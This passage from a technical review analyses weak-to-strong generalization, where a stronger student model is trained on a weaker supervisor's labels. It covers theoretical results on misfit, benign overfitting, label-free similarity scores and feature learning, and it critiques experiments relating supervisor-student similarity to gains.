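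The supervisor's best weight on $q$ is $\sqrt\eta$, so its output is $\eta y+\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$. The coefficient on $y$ is too small by $1-\eta$, which adds $(1-\eta)^2$ to the supervisor's squared error, and the noise term adds $\eta(1-\eta)$, for a total of $1-\eta$. The student's principal feature can reproduce the reduced coefficient but not the noise, so the student's output is $\eta y$ and its error is $(1-\eta)^2$. With $\eta=0.6$, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16.

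Xue and colleagues derive these two errors, and the other outcome measures follow by arithmetic. The gain is $(1-\eta)-(1-\eta)^2=\eta(1-\eta)$. The misfit on fresh data is the variance of the noise term that the student drops, which is also $\eta(1-\eta)$. The ceiling model's error is close to zero, so the PGR is $\eta(1-\eta)/(1-\eta)=\eta$.

| $\eta$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain, equal to the misfit | PGR |
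|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A more similar supervisor always gives a lower final error and a higher PGR, but the gain peaks at $\eta=0.5$. Below that, the supervisor makes large mistakes but the student copies most of them, and above it the supervisor leaves little to correct. Choosing a supervisor by the gain would therefore favor $\eta=0.5$ over $\eta=0.9$, even though the student's final error is 25 times as large at 0.5.

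The peak also depends on measuring squared error. Suppose the task is only to say whether $y$ is positive. The student's output, $\eta y$, always has the right sign, so with enough data its accuracy is close to 100% at every $\eta$ in the table. The supervisor's accuracy is about 65% at $\eta=0.2$, 78% at 0.6 and 90% at 0.9. The gain in accuracy is therefore largest with the least similar supervisor, at about 35 percentage points, and the PGR is close to 1 in every row.

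In this example, $\eta$ sets both the supervisor's accuracy and its similarity to the student. The student's only principal feature is the truth, so a supervisor that becomes more like the student also becomes more accurate. The table therefore can't show whether similarity helps when accuracy stays the same.

A small change to the example separates the two. Give the student a second principal feature, $z$, which is irrelevant to the task, and compare supervisors that have the same $\eta$ but whose noise $\zeta$ has a different squared correlation, $c$, with $z$. Every supervisor has an error of $1-\eta$, and the ceiling model is the same throughout. The student now copies a share $c$ of the noise, so its error is

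$$(1-\eta)^2+c\,\eta(1-\eta).$$

With $\eta=0.6$, the student's error is 0.16 when $c=0$, 0.28 when $c=0.5$ and 0.40 when $c=1$. At $c=1$ the student reproduces the supervisor's output completely and gains nothing. Of two equally accurate supervisors, the one less similar to the student is better here, because the other's additional similarity lies in a feature that the task doesn't use.

Sharing has a further drawback when labels are noisy. In the variance formula of Dong and colleagues, each fully shared direction adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the student's error. Under the theorem of Xue and colleagues, sharing a direction also lets the student learn whatever part of the task lies along it. Together, these results suggest that sharing a direction lowers the final error when that part of the task has a variance above $\sigma^2/n$. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 true labels, the threshold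 is 0.01, or 1% of the target's variance if that is also 1. This is only a rough rule, since neither theory proves it and it assumes uncorrelated directions.

The student's error in the Gaussian example is exactly the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds a similar relation in two-layer networks with a random first layer, where the stronger model is the wider one. For one common type of network and a target with a single frequency-like component, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. The derivation relies on a Gaussian approximation. The improvement can be smaller or disappear if the target has several such components or training stops at a different time.

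### Fitting the supervisor's labels without repeating its mistakes

The student in the Gaussian example fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise $\zeta$. Its principal feature is unrelated to $\zeta$, but its faint features allow it to fit the noise. They are random and so numerous that each training input has its own combination of them, nearly at right angles to that of any other input. The head can therefore adjust its output for one training input by adding weight along that input's combination, while barely changing its output for other inputs.

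A new input has a different combination, nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the memorised adjustments barely affect the student's prediction. The prediction depends almost entirely on what the student learned through its principal feature. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, because the model fits the errors in its training labels without repeating them on new data.

Suppose the student's principal feature has strength 1, its faint features contribute an effective penalty $\gamma_s$ of 0.01, and its explicit penalty $\beta_s$ is 0.0001. On the training inputs, the student reproduces $0.01/0.0101$, or about 99%, of any label pattern unrelated to its principal feature. On new inputs, it reproduces almost none of that pattern, but it still reproduces $1/1.0101$, also about 99%, of the part of the labels that lies along the principal feature.

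The faint features must not be too strong as a group. If $\gamma_s$ were 1 in this illustration, the student would apply only about half of the principal pattern to new inputs, because it would have used the faint features to fit the rest during training. In the Gaussian example, Xue and colleagues therefore assume that the total variance of the faint features is small compared with the number of inputs.

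Their general theorem has three conditions. The faint features must be even enough, and strong enough compared with the explicit penalty, for the student to fit any set of labels. The ceiling model must be nearly perfect. The quantity in the main theorem, $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)y\rVert^2/N$, must be smaller than the supervisor's error by some fixed amount. The student's error on new data is then lower than the supervisor's by at least about that amount, even though the student fits the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly.

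This is why misfit has to be measured on fresh data. At $\eta=0.6$, the student's squared error against the supervisor's labels is close to 0 on the training inputs and 0.24 on new ones. A researcher who measured agreement only on the training inputs would conclude that the student had copied every mistake.

Xue and colleagues contrast their result with earlier theories in which a student corrects mistakes only by failing to fit them. Long training is still not always safe, because if the student's principal features correlate with a mistake, the student repeats it on new data as well. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall during training on chat preferences, so the overfitting there was not benign.

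### Predicting the student's error without labels

The main theorem contains the true labels $y$. To do without them, Xue and colleagues replace the exact expression with an upper bound:

$$\text{prediction gap}\le C\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}}^2+o(1).$$

Here $C$ is the mean squared label, and the operator norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\text{op}}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a list of numbers. Because $C$ is constant for a given task, the norm alone can rank the supervisors. Computing the norm requires both models' features on the same unlabelled inputs.

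A lower value means the supervisor's principal features cover the student's better, and it predicts a lower final error but not a larger gain. In the Gaussian example, the squared norm is $1-\eta$ when penalties are negligible, so the supervisor at $\eta=0.9$ has the lowest value in the table and also the smallest gain.

Unlike CKA or the principal angles, the score depends on which model is the supervisor and which is the student. Without penalties, a feature that only the student has can raise the score, but one that only the supervisor has cannot. If the supervisor has at least as many principal directions as the student, the norm is the sine of the largest principal angle between the two sets of directions. It therefore reflects the student direction that the supervisor covers worst, whereas the mean squared cosine averages over all the student's directions.

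A second bound uses $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)P_s\rVert_{\text{op}}$ and the ceiling model's error:

$$\text{prediction gap}\le\left(\sqrt{C}\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)P_s\rVert_{\text{op}}+\sqrt{\text{ceiling error}}\right)^2+o(1).$$

The second bound is tighter when the ceiling model is good. In the Gaussian example at $\eta=0.6$, the first bound is 0.4 and the second is 0.16, which equals the true value. In practice, the two norms predicted the students' errors about equally well.

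Without the labels, the norm can only describe the worst possible task for a pair of models, and the actual task may be much easier. Suppose the models in the Gaussian example keep their features, but the true label is the supervisor's feature $q$. The supervisor then makes no errors, while the student and the ceiling model both have an error of $1-\eta$. The prediction gap is zero and the gain is negative, but the squared norm is still $1-\eta$, as it was when the student improved on its supervisor.

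The norm can also reach its maximum too easily. Without penalties, it equals 1 whenever the student has more principal directions than the supervisor, because the student can then express at least one pattern that the supervisor can't reproduce at all. For this reason, all the supervisors in the variation with the irrelevant feature $z$ have a norm of 1, although their students' errors range from 0.16 to 0.40. Penalties help somewhat by giving less weight to the student's faint directions, but the score then depends on how a researcher sets the penalties.

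Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that unlabelled data cannot, in general, determine the weak-to-strong gain. They construct two tasks with identical inputs, supervisor outputs and trained students, but the gain is −1 on one task and 3 on the other. Xue and colleagues assume exact knowledge of how the supervisor was trained, which rules out some possible targets but doesn't usually determine the gain. Li and Cai therefore describe the label-free score as predicting trends "under particular representation models".

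### Tests with real models

Xue and colleagues tested the score on three groups of models. In each test, they trained one student separately on the labels of many supervisors and compared the student's final error with the score.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What they fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three sets of molecular properties | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Two text classification tasks | Linear head |
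| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Whole model |

The molecular test follows the design of Charikar and colleagues but uses many more supervisors, which vary in width (64, 128 or 256 features) and in pretraining (1 to 50 passes). The second test uses embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. Its student, NV-Embed-v2, ranked first on a public leaderboard for such models.

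For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues followed Burns and colleagues' procedure, with one pass over the data. Full fine-tuning leaves no fixed representation from which to compute the score, so they computed it from the pretrained models' internal activations, scaled layer by layer. They call this approach a simple heuristic. Features from the last layer alone gave worse predictions.

In all three tests, supervisors with a lower score tended to produce students with a lower final error. Xue and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the supervisors are in the same order on both quantities, and they report high values throughout. For the 28 language models, the correlation was still around 0.6 on all three datasets under the least favourable settings they tried. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 is roughly 0.3 to 0.8, assuming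 the models are independent. Several come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The second and third tests extend the results beyond the theorem, which concerns squared error. They use cross-entropy for training and measure the share of wrong answers. The third also fine-tunes whole networks, while the theory covers only linear heads.

The settings matter because nobody can directly observe which features are principal. Xue and colleagues keep the directions whose variance is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest. For language model activations, they apply the same rule to individual coordinates, which takes less computation. A second setting, $\beta$, represents all the penalties combined, including effects such as early stopping. The supervisors in a test share one value of $\alpha$ and one of $\beta$, and the student has its own pair, so each test has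 four settings.

In the molecular test, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1 for the supervisors and the student. In the embedding test, $\alpha$ was 0.001 and $\beta$ was 0.0001 for the supervisors, and $\alpha$ was 0.05 and $\beta$ was 0.01 for the student. For the language models, Xue and colleagues tried two values of $\alpha$, seven of the supervisor's $\beta$ and seven of the student's $\beta$, for a total of 98 combinations, and reported the best for each dataset.

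Picking the best combination requires the students' measured errors, and therefore true labels. Someone without labels could compute the score but not tune it this way, so the best correlations for the language models probably overstate how well it would work in practice. The correlation of about 0.6 for the worst combination is more informative, because it shows that the relation doesn't depend on a lucky choice. The score was more sensitive to its settings in the embedding test, where some weakened the correlation, though it stayed clearly positive in most.

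Xue and colleagues also compared the score with model size. In the molecular test, some supervisors with a width of 64 produced better students than some with a width of 128, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining. The score reflected this. Among the smaller language models, with activation vectors of up to 8,000 or 10,000 entries depending on the dataset, vector length and the number of principal coordinates both predicted the student's error poorly, while the score still tracked it.

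The score therefore contains information that size does not, but that information may mostly reflect the supervisor's accuracy. Longer pretraining, for instance, probably makes a small model more accurate and brings its features closer to those of a strong student. The tests do not hold the supervisor's accuracy constant, so they do not show whether the score would still predict which of two equally accurate supervisors produces the better student.

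## Fine-tuning that changes the student's features

A student that trains a linear head on frozen features learns nothing about a part of the task that is absent from the supervisor's labels. In the three-feature example, the truth is $2a+b$ and the labels are $1.5a+0.5c$, so the student learns nothing about $b$. With full fine-tuning, the student can also build new features, and it may retain what it learned before fine-tuning. The rule that Li and Cai prove for linear learners does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning, and it needs a separate correction for a student with a nonzero initialization.

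The starting point can matter even without new features. Suppose pretraining has left the student with a weight of 1 on $b$ and none on $a$, so its error is 4. Training on squared error pulls the weight on $b$ towards zero, so with enough training the student still ends up at $1.5a$, with an error of 1.25.

Several theories of feature learning use a different objective, the correlation loss, which is minus the average product of the label and the student's output. Under this loss, training doesn't change the weight on a feature unrelated to the labels. The weight on $b$ stays at 1 while the weight on $a$ grows, and a student that stops at $1.5a+b$ has an error of 0.25, compared with the supervisor's 1.5. The labels contain no information about $b$ under either loss. The student does better under the correlation loss because training doesn't change what it already knew about $b$. Training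 also has to stop in time, since the weight on $a$ would otherwise grow without limit.

### An easy direction from the supervisor, a hard one from pretraining

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a nonlinear case of this kind. The inputs $x$ are Gaussian, and the true answer depends on two perpendicular directions, $\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$:

$$y=\sigma_e(\beta_e\cdot x)+\sigma_h(\beta_h\cdot x).$$

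The functions $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_h$ determine how hard each direction is to find. If a function has an overall upward or downward trend, like $\sigma(z)=z$, a network with random weights gets a clear signal about the direction from its first training step. The signal is much fainter for a function without such a trend, like $\sigma(z)=z^2-1$. The information exponent, which measures this difference, is 1 for a function with a linear trend, 2 for $z^2-1$ and higher for functions that also lack a quadratic trend. Moniri and Hassani assume that $\sigma_e$ has an exponent of 1 and $\sigma_h$ a higher one.

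They illustrate this with a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. A student with broad pretraining may therefore already have the reasoning and lack only the vocabulary.

Both models are two-layer networks, and each takes one gradient step on its first layer. The supervisor starts from random weights and trains on true labels. Its first-layer weights, $W_w$, pick up the easy direction but not the hard one: as the data and the networks grow in proportion, $\lVert W_w\beta_e\rVert$ tends to a positive number and $\lVert W_w\beta_h\rVert$ to zero. The student's weights, $W_s$, already contain $\beta_h$ before it takes its step on the supervisor's labels. The main theorem is that afterwards

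$$\lVert W_s\beta_e\rVert\to c_e>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert W_s\beta_h\rVert\to c_h>0.$$

The student has then learned the easy direction from the supervisor and kept the hard one from pretraining. It can beat the supervisor because its first layer responds to both parts of the task.

The theorem does not prove this. It covers only the first layer and does not bound the student's error, and the accompanying simulations test other, linear results. It also covers only a single step under the correlation loss, and Moniri and Hassani warn that excessive training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget $\beta_h$. Because the theorem assumes a fixed overlap between the models, it does not show whether a less similar supervisor would be better.

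One of their linear results does vary the student's pretrained features. Both models use the same inputs, which vary equally in every direction, but pretraining has stretched the student's features along one direction. The correlation between that direction and the true weights is $\zeta$. The student's error minus the supervisor's tends to

$$\Delta-\zeta^2\Delta_\Gamma,\qquad\Delta_\Gamma\ge0,$$

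where $\Delta$ is the difference between two models without the stretched direction. In simulations with 500 input dimensions and the best possible penalty for the supervisor, the student never won when $\zeta$ was small, but did at higher values if its own penalty was suitable.

Changing $\zeta$ does not change the similarity between the two models. Their linear heads can produce the same outputs, so every principal angle is zero, and CKA depends on how strongly the direction is stretched but not on where it points. The student improves because its features suit the task better.

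### Finding a direction within a known subspace

Moniri and Hassani give the student the exact hard direction and follow one step of training. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give it less information and follow many steps. Their setting is a reward model for chatbot replies. The vector $x$ represents a prompt and a reply, and the true reward is a sum over $K$ tasks,

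$$r^*(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k^*(\theta_k\cdot x),$$

each with its own direction $\theta_k$. The supervisor is a small network specialised in one target task, $\kappa$. The student has a group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has shown it that the target direction $\theta_\kappa$ lies somewhere in a subspace $V_\kappa$ with $s$ dimensions, far fewer than the $d$ dimensions of the inputs, but not which direction in $V_\kappa$ it is.

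Two techniques make the search easier. First, the student generates its own training inputs, nearly all of which lie in $V_\kappa$, whereas Burns and colleagues used a fixed dataset. Second, the student clips each of the supervisor's outputs to a narrow range and trains on $z e^z$, where $z$ is the clipped value. For an even function, one that gives an input and its negative the same value, this transformation lowers the effective information exponent to 2.

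The labels must be accurate. Let $\varepsilon_w$ be the supervisor's average absolute error relative to the size of the target reward, $\tilde\varepsilon_w$ the misalignment of its neurons with $\theta_\kappa$, and $1-\lambda_\kappa$ the share of inputs that come from other tasks. The largest of these, $\mathcal{E}_s$, can be at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{s}$, or about 0.09 when $s=128$. The theorem then guarantees, for any $\tilde\varepsilon$ no smaller than roughly $\mathcal{E}_s$, that a constant share of the student's target neurons reach

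$$\theta_\kappa\cdot\hat w\ge1-\tilde\varepsilon$$

with high probability, where $\hat w$ is a neuron's trained weight vector, scaled to length 1. If $\tilde\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{s}$, this takes around $s^{3/2}$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The student thus learns a direction that it did not have at the start. But its guaranteed misalignment can't be smaller than $\mathcal{E}_s$, which includes the supervisor's own, so the theorem doesn't put it ahead of the supervisor on the target task. Awano and Suzuki locate the student's advantage in the other tasks, which the supervisor never learned. They prove that a neuron for another task $k$, with starting weights $w$, loses at most about

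$$\lVert\Sigma_\kappa w\rVert^2+\tilde\varepsilon+\chi_k/\sqrt{s}$$

of its alignment with $\theta_k$. Here $\Sigma_\kappa w$ is the part of $w$ that lies in $V_\kappa$, and $\chi_k$ is small when task $k$ has many more neurons than the target task or counts for less in the reward.

In a synthetic test with two tasks, $d$ was 1,024, $s$ was 128 and the task directions had a correlation of 0.3. After 10,000 steps, the target neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions had an alignment of about 0.95 with $\theta_\kappa$. The other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction.

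For comparison, Awano and Suzuki trained the same network directly on the target task with true rewards. After 20 million steps, its target neurons had not converged, while the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction. The direct training also used inputs from all $d$ dimensions and left the labels untransformed, so the difference in forgetting may come entirely from those changes rather than from using true labels instead of weak ones.

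The theorem does not cover the output layer, where the result for frozen features applies again. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting this layer to the supervisor's labels by penalised regression would drive the weights on the other tasks' neurons to zero, because the labels contain no signal for them. The student would still have the features, but they would no longer affect its output. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalising changes to these weights from their pretrained values.

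The theorem also leaves the similarity between the two models fixed, since $V_\kappa$ always contains the supervisor's target direction. The overlap $\lVert\Sigma_\kappa w\rVert^2$ does vary, but it is between two parts of the student. It affects how much the student forgets, but varying it can't show the effect of a less similar supervisor.

### Starting close enough to the truth

In Awano and Suzuki's model, pretraining narrows the search and protects other skills. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the student can learn the target at all. The target is $f(v_*\cdot x)$, the supervisor outputs $f(v_w\cdot x)$ and the student outputs $f(w\cdot x)$, where $f$ is a known nonlinear function with information exponent at least 3. The inputs are Gaussian and vary more along one direction, $v$, than along the others.

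The student's pretraining consists of finding the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled data. This gives it an estimate of $v$, which helps if $v$ is close to $v_*$. Adapting an earlier result, the paper shows that a randomly initialised student makes essentially no progress, even with true labels, when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

With it, the student starts in a region around the truth where $w\cdot v_*\ge\tau$. The supervisor's labels may change the average gradient by at most $\phi$, and the theorem requires

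$$\phi\le\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{2}},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the true loss curves around $v_*$. Under this and other conditions on the data and the step size, the expected squared distance between the student and the truth after $T$ steps satisfies, up to a term that vanishes in high dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_T-v_*\rVert^2\le q^T(2-2\tau)+(1-q^T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right).$$

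The factor $q$ is slightly below 1, $\delta$ sets the step size, and $G$ bounds the noise in the gradients. The influence of the starting distance fades, leaving an error floor that comes partly from the random noise of training and partly from the supervisor's bias.

The theorem guarantees that the student gets closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the supervisor lies outside the region. The proof relies on an inequality for the gradient $g(w)$ of the average loss against the supervisor's labels, which holds everywhere in the region:

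$$g(w)\cdot(w-v_*)\ge\mu\lVert w-v_*\rVert^2-\phi\lVert w-v_*\rVert.$$

A supervisor fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient is zero at $w=v_w$. If $v_w$ is in the region, the inequality gives $\lVert v_w-v_*\rVert\le\phi/\mu$. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth is then at most $\phi^2/\mu^2$, while the student's bound is always at least twice that. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the student improves on the supervisor in this case, although it may.

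In synthetic tests, a student that started with an alignment of 0.1 never beat its supervisor in 2,000 steps, while students that started at 0.7 or more quickly did. With further training, those students' error moved back towards the supervisor's. This fits the model, because the student can represent the supervisor exactly and will copy it if it trains for long enough. The region of starting points from which students beat the supervisor had a radius of up to about 50 degrees in the tests, while the proof guarantees only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three example functions.

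Yao, Wang and colleagues then tested real language models, using as students 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models such as Pythia-1B, and the tasks were to choose the more helpful or the less harmful chatbot reply. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Performance rose in later versions and then levelled off, with fluctuations.

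These students trained only a linear head on frozen features, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning changes the features. It does show how much the student's own features matter. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the accuracy of a linear head trained to detect the concept accounted for about 90% of the variance in weak-to-strong performance. This is close to comparing each student with its own ceiling, since both measures depend on how well a linear head can use the same features.

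Neither the theorem nor the experiment addresses similarity. The theorem treats each model's closeness to the truth separately and has no term for the overlap between their features. The experiment changed the student's features during pretraining, but the researchers did not measure how similar those features were to the supervisor's.

### Learning a hard cue without pretraining

In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student has no pretraining but can still learn a signal that its supervisor cannot represent. Each input has three patches in random order, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given label. A hard signal is sometimes a pattern and sometimes its negative, so the supervisor, a linear network, can't use it. The student is a two-layer network that can have separate filters for the pattern and its negative.

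Some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard ones and some both. The supervisor labels nearly all inputs with an easy signal correctly and guesses on the rest. In a simulation by Oh, Song and Yun, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both, so the supervisor's accuracy should be about $0.4+0.3+0.15=0.85$. They measured 0.851.

The student learns the hard signal from the inputs that contain both signals. In this simulation, 60% of inputs have a hard signal, and the supervisor labels three quarters of those correctly (45% of all inputs). Its labels therefore correlate with the hard signal, even though the supervisor never uses it. A linear head on frozen features could exploit the same correlation if those features already detected the pattern and its negative. Fine-tuning also lets the student build such features.

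How well this works depends on the number of supervisor labels and on when training stops. With 75 labels, the student memorised the noise and ended near the supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000, it fitted the labels but still ended above the supervisor. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it started to fit the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues prove that the memorising student's final accuracy depends on whether the number of labels passes a threshold. They also prove that, when labels are abundant, stopping early at the right point gives a student that answers correctly on every training input, including the mislabelled ones.

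On a set of handwritten digits with 4 to 9 dimmed to make a hard signal, the average gain was −1.4 points with 500 supervisor labels, 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500 and 0.7 with 2,500. The student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between the five runs at each label count, so this rise and fall is only suggestive.

The share of inputs with both signals matters in this theory, and it is a property of the data. Oh and colleagues keep the two architectures fixed, so their results don't show whether a supervisor with different features would be better.

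### How far pretrained features move

If fine-tuning replaces most of the student's features, an overlap measured beforehand may poorly predict what the student can copy. None of these theories comes with a measurement of how far a real pretrained student's features move when it trains on a supervisor's labels. Xue and colleagues' score, computed before training, still tracked the errors of a fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B, but that is indirect evidence.

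*SliceFine* (2025) offers some guidance from ordinary fine-tuning, using CKA to compare language models' features before and after. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, the final layer stayed close to its pretrained state. On film-review sentiment and on judging whether sentences are grammatical, CKA fell as the update to the network became less restricted, especially in the upper layers. How much the features change therefore depends on the task and the fine-tuning method.

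*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that feature movement was closely related to how much zero-shot ability the image model CLIP retained, meaning its ability to do tasks without training examples for them. CKA after the first of six passes over the data predicted final retention about as well as CKA at the end did, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.960. On a satellite-image task, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy with 41.2% retention, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 95.2% accuracy with 86.4% retention.

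The size of the weight change predicted retention poorly. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning runs did, but retention was 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for the full run. If weak-to-strong training behaves the same way, which layers are trained could determine whether the student keeps the pretrained features that its supervisor lacks. The early prediction may be specific to this training schedule, in which the typical run made 40% of its total weight change during the first pass.

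A more direct test would compare the student with its ceiling model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar comparison between models fine-tuned on clean and on noisy data, using CKA and cosine similarity at every layer. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity also falls if training only rotates the features. High CKA between a student and its ceiling model, alongside a large gap in accuracy, would suggest that the supervisor's mistakes had mainly affected the student's head.

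## Experiments on output similarity across model pairs

Most theory about dissimilar supervisors concerns features, but outputs are easier to compare across ordinary language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar a supervisor's answers were to the student's before weak-to-strong training, then checked whether less similar pairs led to larger improvements.

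Goel and colleagues hypothesize that a dissimilar supervisor helps because it has knowledge the student lacks. They call this complementary knowledge, and it shows up as items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Dong and colleagues' theory instead attributes the benefit to the student picking up fewer of the supervisor's random errors. Both accounts predict larger gains at lower similarity, so a correlation between similarity and gain can't show which is correct.

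### Twelve pairs and fifteen tasks

The three students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The four supervisors, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-2 and a small Llama 3.2. The paper lists the Llama supervisor as the 1-billion-parameter version in one table and the 3-billion version in another. The 3-billion version is probably correct, because the other is also on the list of discarded models. Every supervisor trained every student on 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging grammar, film reviews and reading comprehension, for a total of 180 runs.

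The experiments followed the procedure of Burns and colleagues. Each task had 10,000 training examples, split at random between supervisor and student, along with 1,000 validation examples and 5,000 test examples. All fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and ran for three passes over the data. The student's training objective included the confidence term.

A pretrained language model has no yes-or-no output, so Goel and colleagues trained a classification head on the student to get its starting accuracy. They then used CAPA to measure how similar this initial student was to the fine-tuned supervisor on the validation examples. CAPA measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance given the two models' accuracies.

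| Model | Average accuracy | Compared with the student's start |
|---|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 points |
| Student after training | 82.5% | +7.4 points |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% | +11.2 points |
| Ceiling with complementary knowledge | 89.2% | +14.1 points |

The last row counts an item as correct if either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets it right. Goel and colleagues correlate similarity with the student's gain over its own starting performance. They do not report how similarity relates to the gain over the supervisor, which averages only 3.3 points.

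### The correlation

Across the 180 runs, students tended to improve more over their starting performance when their answers were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, where −1 would mean that all the points lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

Part of this correlation could come from the supervisor's accuracy. A supervisor that is much more accurate than the student has more to teach, and it also tends to disagree with the student more. Goel and colleagues controlled for this with a partial correlation, which subtracts from both similarity and the gain whatever a straight line can predict from the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, then correlates the remainders. The correlation shrank to −0.35. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the gain that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained,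 compared with 72% of all the variation before the adjustment.

The choice of similarity score made little difference. Error consistency, which uses only the answers, gave nearly the same pattern as CAPA, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the models were. A third score, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' output probabilities, showed the same trend with more scatter.

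### Variation between tasks

The experiment mostly compares different tasks, whereas someone choosing a supervisor needs to compare candidates on one task. When Goel and colleagues coloured the points by task, they found that similarity depended mainly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task. The correlation therefore shows that students gain more on tasks where the models agree less. Goel and colleagues themselves describe the result as helping to explain why weak-to-strong gains vary from task to task.

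The 180 runs, which cover 12 model pairs on each of 15 tasks, are not independent observations. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation would be about −0.47 to −0.21. At the other extreme, if each task counts as a single observation, the interval is about −0.74 to 0.22, which includes zero. The true uncertainty lies between the two. The unadjusted correlation of −0.85 would be statistically significant even with 15 observations.

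A relation between supervisors on the same task could still exist, but it would be hard to detect in this experiment. Based on simulations by Klein and colleagues, the confidence interval for error consistency would be roughly 0.13 wide with 1,000 validation items, which could easily hide small differences between supervisors.

The correlation would probably have been weaker if Goel and colleagues had kept all the supervisors and tasks they started with. They removed SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B because these supervisors made some students worse. All three were less accurate than the student's starting point. Models with unequal accuracy can't have a high error consistency, so the discarded pairs probably combined low similarity with a negative gain, the opposite of the reported trend. The researchers also dropped HellaSwag, a task on which both weak and strong models often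 scored below 60%. Two models that are mostly guessing will show little similarity and probably little gain.

### A low starting accuracy can produce both

Controlling for the accuracy gap does not control for the student's initial accuracy. A 5-point gap could mean a student at 60% and a supervisor at 65%, or a student at 90% and a supervisor at 95%.

Suppose each model always answers certain items correctly and guesses on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. The student always answers 20% of items correctly on a hard task and 80% on an easy one. On both tasks, the supervisor always answers those same items correctly, plus another 10% of the total.

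| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Student's starting accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 65% | 95% |
| Accuracy gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Error consistency | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gain over the start if training removes a quarter of the student's errors | 10 points | 2.5 points |

The supervisor has the same amount of extra knowledge in both cases, yet the hard task has half the similarity and four times the gain. Similarity is lower because the student guesses on most items in the hard task, and its guesses match the supervisor's answers only by chance. The student also has many more errors left to correct, which leaves room for a larger gain. Across such tasks, similarity and gain would be negatively correlated even after controlling for the accuracy gap and with no change in the supervisor's knowledge.

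Goel and colleagues' way of measuring similarity makes this more likely, because they compared a supervisor fine-tuned for the task with a student that had only a new head. Some tasks need little more than that head. On others, the student has useful knowledge that only fine-tuning brings out, so it starts with low accuracy, agrees little with the supervisor and then improves a lot. Burns and colleagues call this elicitation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity score can't capture the latent knowledge in the strong student's representations.

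The starting student also affects both of the correlated variables, similarity to the supervisor and gain. If its head happens to fit a task badly, it agrees less with the supervisor and the measured gain is larger, even if the final model is the same. For example, a student that ends at 80% accuracy gains 10 points if it started at 70% and 20 points if it started at 60%.

Comparing the supervisor with the ceiling model instead would remove much of the problem, because both were fine-tuned on true labels. Relating similarity to the student's final accuracy within each task, with the supervisor's accuracy held fixed, would also remove much of it.

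### Where the trained student is right

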